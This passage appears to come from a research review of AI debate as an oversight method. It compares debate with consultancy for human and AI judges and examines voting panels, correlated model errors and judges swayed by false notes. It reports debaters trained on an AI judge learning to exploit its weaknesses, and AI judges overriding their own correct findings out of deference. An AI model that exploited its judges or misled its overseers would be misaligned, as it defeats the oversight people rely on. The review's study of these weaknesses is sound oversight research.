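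In 91 of the 165 debates where the judge's first answer was wrong, the judge still sided with the wrong debater. Training on those verdicts would reward defending an error the judge already believed more often than defending the truth. If the pool also included judges who started out right, then at the rates in the table, the correct answer would get most of the votes on a claim unless more than about 87% of the judges began with the wrong answer. That assumes a widespread misconception is no harder to correct than any other error, which seems optimistic.

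### Confidence after the arguments

Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in the debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in the consultancies. Judges would have scored 0.25 by giving every claim a 50% chance of being true, so they did worse than that after hearing a consultant.

The judges improved but were still overconfident, especially when they rated their confidence above 80. Someone who was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would score 0.21, better than the judges did after a debate. The ratings are also hard to interpret as probabilities. One judge answered "true" with a confidence of 20, but someone who thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true would answer "false". Some judges were presumably rating how strongly they felt.

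Judges who were still wrong after hearing the arguments often became more confident in their answer. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy raised their confidence by 20 points on average. Those who stayed wrong through a debate, where they heard the case against their answer, still raised it by about 10.

### The same judges, in a fixed order

All 68 judges took part in consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group, and they also had more practice.

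The selected judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, since first judgments were only about two points more accurate in the debates. But thoughtful people who have already met several misleading consultants may be less likely to be persuaded to abandon a right answer, which could partly explain why debate did better at avoiding harmful reversals. They may also be more willing to reconsider a wrong answer, which could have widened the gap between debate and the consultant who repeated the judge's mistake. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection. The researchers would have had to randomise the order to remove the effect of practice as well.

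The results are also less certain than they would be if each session had a different judge. Each judge completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If any two debate verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the 448 debates would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. Some of the paper's statistical models account for differences between judges, but the chi-square tests of how often answers changed treat every session as independent.

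### Arguments from sources the judges couldn't check

Rahman and colleagues used two AI models to classify the arguments in their experiment. The debaters offered contrary evidence in 67% of cases and pointed out a contradiction or fallacy in only 7% to 8%. Offering contrary evidence is simpler than the strategy Irving and colleagues describe, in which an honest debater wins by exposing a lie.

Debaters drew their evidence from web sources that the researchers had compiled for each claim, with accurate sources supporting the true side and misinformation supporting the false one. Consultants had the same kind of material. Accurate sources were plentiful, but finding misinformation often required a targeted search of unreliable sites, so debaters defending the truth probably had better material to cite. This advantage would be smaller on a question where most sources repeat the misconception.

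Judges saw the citations but couldn't read the sources, so if they asked about a study's limitations, they had to rely on a debater's answer. Debate is meant for situations like this, where the AIs know things the judge doesn't, and it may help only in such situations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that null results are especially common when nothing is hidden from the judge. In its experiments, which used AI judges on code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Removing the rebuttals from those debates made no measurable difference, so three rounds may be more than judges need, but nobody tested a shorter version with the COVID-19 judges.

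One published transcript shows how a debate can mislead judges who can't do further research. The dataset labels as false the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19. A sceptical judge agreed with the label at first, with a confidence of 53. The debater for the claim cited a British study in which 43% of male donors but only 29% of female donors had enough antibodies in their plasma. The other debater conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first but argued that their levels fall faster. The judge switched to "true", with a confidence of 78.

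The analysis counts this as a harmful reversal, but the judge had good reasons to switch, given the evidence presented. The claim could refer to either initial or lasting levels. If other labels are equally debatable, some of the harmful reversals in the table weren't errors of judgment, and some of the corrective ones may not have been improvements.

### General beliefs and specific claims

The two groups disagreed about the pandemic but were right about specific claims almost equally often. Across both formats, 64% of the mainstream judges' first judgments were right, compared with 61% of the sceptics'. Someone who believes masks work may still not know whether cloth masks are worse than surgical ones, and someone who thinks masks are useless may accept that cloth masks are worse more readily than someone who wears a mask.

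The table therefore defines congenial errors by the judge's first answer to the claim rather than by group. The two definitions can conflict. In another transcript, a sceptical judge correctly accepted a claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. A consultant then argued that the real problem was poor ventilation. The judge changed the answer to "false" with a confidence of 100, and commented, "that is good to hear, i think the spread of covid was over rated". The error was uncongenial by the judge's first answer, but clearly congenial to the judge's general view of the pandemic.

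If many sessions were like this one, the table understates how often judges accepted errors that suited their broader beliefs. Many of its wrong first answers may also have been little more than guesses, which should be easier to correct than convictions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about mistaken answers than about mistaken world views. In a later experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers wrote each false claim to fit a false general belief and gave each judge only one debate.

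### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o and gave it profiles based on the participants, including their age, politics, education and answers to questions about COVID-19. With these profiles, the AI judges were correct after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The researchers think this suggests that such judges could help supervise advanced AI systems.

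Surprisingly, a model imitating people, half of them sceptics, was more accurate than either the people or the model alone. The instructions may partly explain this. The prompts with profiles also told the judge to count evidence as verified only if it came with a source address, to challenge claims without citations and to watch for repeated evidence. The prompts without profiles were less demanding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the profile.

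The profiles also didn't bring GPT-4o's verdicts any closer to those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judge in 66% of debates with a profile and 68% without one. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of debates even if their errors were unrelated, and the corresponding figure for GPT-4o without a profile is 58%. The judges with profiles therefore shared fewer of the human judges' errors, relative to what accuracy alone would produce. That may be desirable in a supervisor, but it makes them a poor substitute for people in research on human bias. Their prompts also didn't ask for a verdict before the debate, so the results can't show whether the arguments corrected any errors or GPT-4o already knew the answers.

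In one version, the debaters knew the AI judge's profile and could tailor their arguments to it. Accuracy was 78.5% in this version and 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the profile, so knowing it gave the false side no visible advantage. But these debaters were only told to win, not trained to do so. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debaters trained on an AI judge's verdicts, suggests that such training leads debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. In that study, limits of up to 150 words per statement prevented this, but they also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

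## AI debate and voting panels with judges who start out wrong

In the COVID-19 experiment, people's general views of the pandemic barely predicted which specific claims they would get wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which a false general belief would point judges towards a particular false claim. Their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is the extended version of one accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They collected 507 judgments from people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

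### False beliefs about little-known technology

The ten topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. For each topic, judges first chose between a true and a false general belief, and then between two specific statements. On supersonic aircraft, the false belief was that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The other was that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. The second statement is false, but only it fits the false belief.

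Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then debated the statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so one debater had to keep arguing that supersonic aircraft don't work. Judges read the finished debate and answered again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an assigned statement, and judges could question it.

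The design worked reasonably well. In the three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate, 65% of judges with the true general belief initially answered correctly, compared with 28% of those with the false one. Here, a congenial error is a wrong answer that fits a false general belief.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One of the "true" beliefs is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ. The researchers kept 507 of about 690 participants, excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly and randomly removing some others to balance the two beliefs.

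### A debate group that began below chance

Accuracy rose significantly among the 92 people in the debate condition, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low. The other four groups started between 50% and 52%, as one would expect from people who are mostly guessing. If a group has guessed badly and some members guess again, its accuracy will tend to rise towards 50% even if they learn nothing.

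The answer changes suggest how much of the rise random switching could explain. In the debate group, 19 people went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been improvements, because more people started out wrong. Accuracy would then have risen by about 4 percentage points instead of 16. Random switching would produce a split as favourable as the actual one less than 2% of the time, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stricter reading treats the whole climb to 50% as regression and attributes only the remaining 7.6 points to the debate. With 92 people, that gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%.

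Two other groups provide better evidence. They also answered before and after reading a debate, and discussed it only after their second answer. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Accuracy across all three groups started at 48.5%, which leaves little room for regression to the mean, and rose to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). Debate therefore seems to help people with these questions, but the effect is probably smaller than the headline figure.

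### Errors corrected and right answers kept

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind changed. The table combines the three debate groups.

| | After a debate | After a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer, false general belief: corrected | 34 of 103 (33%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Wrong first answer, true general belief: corrected | 24 of 64 (38%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
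| Right first answer, false general belief: abandoned | 11 of 40 (28%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Right first answer, true general belief: abandoned | 14 of 117 (12%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |

After a debate, judges corrected about a third of their congenial errors and nearly the same share of their other errors. Consultancy worked about as well for correcting errors overall, with judges correcting 41% of them compared with 35% after a debate. But judges also abandoned 44% of their right answers after a consultancy, compared with 16% after a debate. The COVID-19 experiment showed the same pattern with a different topic, different judges and different debating models. Together, the two experiments suggest that debate helps mainly by making it harder for a misleading advocate to talk judges out of right answers.

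Judges with a false general belief were still wrong 56% of the time after a debate, down from 72%. At these rates, a pool of raters would reward the false statement more often than the true one if more than about 77% held the false belief.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because accuracy changed significantly in the debate group but not in the consultancy group. That comparison doesn't test whether the two groups differ from each other, and they don't report such a test for human judges. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, with a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Combining the debate groups narrows the interval to between 2 points lower and 22 points higher. An experiment would need nearly 400 judges in each group to detect a 10-point difference reliably. The fall in abandoned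 right answers is large enough to detect even in groups of this size, although the researchers didn't plan in advance to test it.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

### A different question on the same topic

A debate would be more useful if it corrected a judge's general belief as well as the answer to one question. In a test of this, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. A judge convinced by the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the likelier answer.

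These judges got 50.6% of the first questions right and 58.4% of the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since the result is almost the same as when judges answered the question under debate. But the 95% interval, from 49% to 67%, includes chance. The difference between the two debate conditions could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with full transfer and with none. The rise came from judges with the false general belief, who went from 31% to 48%, while those with the true belief slipped from 73% to 71%.

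### When voting helps

A vote can correct individual mistakes only if the judges make them on different questions. Suppose three judges answer six questions, and each gets two wrong.

| How the mistakes fall | Each judge is right on | The majority is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge misses two questions that the others get right | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All three miss the same two questions | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
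| Each pair of judges shares one mistake | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Individual judges are equally accurate in every row, but voting makes the panel perfectly accurate in the first row, makes no difference in the second and lowers accuracy in the third.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards, rather than by running a separate experiment. With simple majority voting, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so that one person at 90 could outvote two at 40, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

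Both figures are for votes, so most of that rise came from the debate. After the debate, individuals in the three debate groups were right 58.6% of the time, so majority voting added about 4 points. Weighting votes by confidence added another 3 points, or two of the 72 groups. The votes come from the same people as the earlier results, including those who began below chance, so they don't independently confirm those results.

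Confidence may help. In the researchers' analysis, 61% of judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

Majority voting widened the accuracy gap between people who held the true general belief and people who held the false one. After the debate, groups in which most members held the true belief voted correctly 83% of the time, compared with 42% for groups in which most held the false one. Voting makes errors more likely when the voters are usually wrong, so debate would have to raise the accuracy of people with a false belief above 50% before voting among them could help.

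### Discussion after the debate

In one condition, groups of two to four judges discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. This gave judges a chance to tell each other what they had missed, but their accuracy did not improve. It went from 63.0% to 62.2%, with six people changing to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so a gain of more than about 5 points is unlikely. Among those with a false general belief, accuracy was 48% both before and after the discussion.

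In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI judges that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't significant. Confidence rose by about 5 points in both conditions, although accuracy barely improved.

### AI judges with an assigned belief

AI judges would be cheaper than people and better informed about these topics. Without an assigned belief, the five commercial models in the study chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. So to study false beliefs, Carro and colleagues had to state them in the models' instructions. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after a debate.

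| Judge | False belief assigned | True belief assigned | No belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 85.3 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 84.8 → 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1 → 7.6 | 99.0 → 100 | 92.9 → 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 → 26.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 86.4 → 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 → 20.2 | 97.0 → 100 | 91.8 → 91.3 |

When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were wrong more often after a two-sided debate than before it, although the change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still wrong four times out of five. Consultancy, by contrast, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 11% to 21% when the assigned belief was false, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true, as if its answers followed whichever advocate it was given.

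These models probably did not hold false beliefs the way people do. They were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective and not rely on general knowledge, but they could revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that sticks to the false answer may just be following the first part of these instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models play a mistaken judge than of how debate affects a model's own errors.

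This problem doesn't affect the results without an assigned belief, which are also mixed. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Smaller open models did worse after a debate, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. The researchers found this by running every debate in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

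A weak judge doesn't always do badly, however. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a weakened AI judge benefited more than a standard one from letting the first debater reply to its critic. With that reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without it. That experiment used trained debaters, whereas Carro and colleagues used models without further training.

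### Panels of AI judges

Majority voting rarely corrected an error that most judges shared. When two of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were assigned the false belief, the panel's majority vote was right 12.1% of the time, both before and after the debate. In panels of identical judges, discussion did not significantly change accuracy when the judges could keep disagreeing, but accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority often gave way, whether or not they were right.

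Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that used different models and demographic profiles. In these panels, minority judges switched 28% of the time when they were wrong and 11% of the time when they were right. In panels of seven identical judges, they switched 9% of the time when wrong and 17% when right. Carro and colleagues varied the models and profiles together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

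Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors, though. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper uses a standard formula to express how much independent information a panel contains:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical. The correlation was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

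The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the nine models had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Human annotators had 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, so their errors were much less alike. But the right answer in this test is whatever most of 100 people chose, so the comparison can't detect misconceptions that most people share, which are the ones that matter most for confirmation bias.

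Better models may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Three recent models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92% of the time on average. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. For five weaker open models, the correlation was 0.20.

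But a more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that a panel of eleven strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. *SLMJury (2026)*, which tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, reports that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. It also found that no debate among the judges did better than its strongest member.

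### False notes to AI judges that can check the work

Some AI judges can run the code or query the database themselves instead of relying on arguments. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this keeps a suggested verdict from swaying them. Four AI models judged whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. Each model judged every task three times without a suggestion, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then judged the task three more times after reading a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

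The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and then failed the agent out of deference to the expert. Brown and colleagues used other AI models to classify the reversals, and attributed 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals to this kind of deference, in which the judge finds the right answer and then overrides it. Both Claude judges were also more likely to defer the longer they had investigated, so telling them to investigate longer probably wouldn't help.

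In these experiments, the judge's belief comes from someone else's verdict, and the judge had reached a different verdict before without seeing it. The closest human counterpart is trust in a source, as with the teachers whose wrong grades stayed too close to a supposed colleague's. Saying in the note that the work contained errors had much more effect than asking the judge to check for them, and "definitely" had more effect than "might".

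The researchers tried four simple remedies with one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured what share of the verdicts that were right without the note became wrong with it (harmful reversals), and what share of those that were wrong became right (corrective reversals).

| | Harmful reversals | Corrective reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Note, no remedy | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
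| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harmful reversals, but it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. It improves overall accuracy for any judge that would be right more than about 58% of the time without the note. If a judge would be right on 80 of 100 tasks, for example, the note makes it abandon about 14 right verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones, which leaves 72 right. With the warning, it abandons 4 and corrects 2 or 3, which leaves about 78. This assumes, as in the experiment, that every note contradicts the judge and is therefore wrong whenever the judge is right. Real reviewers are presumably more reliable than that, so ignoring them would do more harm.

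Some of the lost corrections were also of little value. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the corrective reversals came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge mostly went along with a note that happened to be right. However, Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it might work less well against an unexpected kind.

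Developers could instead use sequential unmasking, withholding the note until the judge has recorded its own verdict. This might preserve the corrections from a further check, but Brown and colleagues didn't test it.
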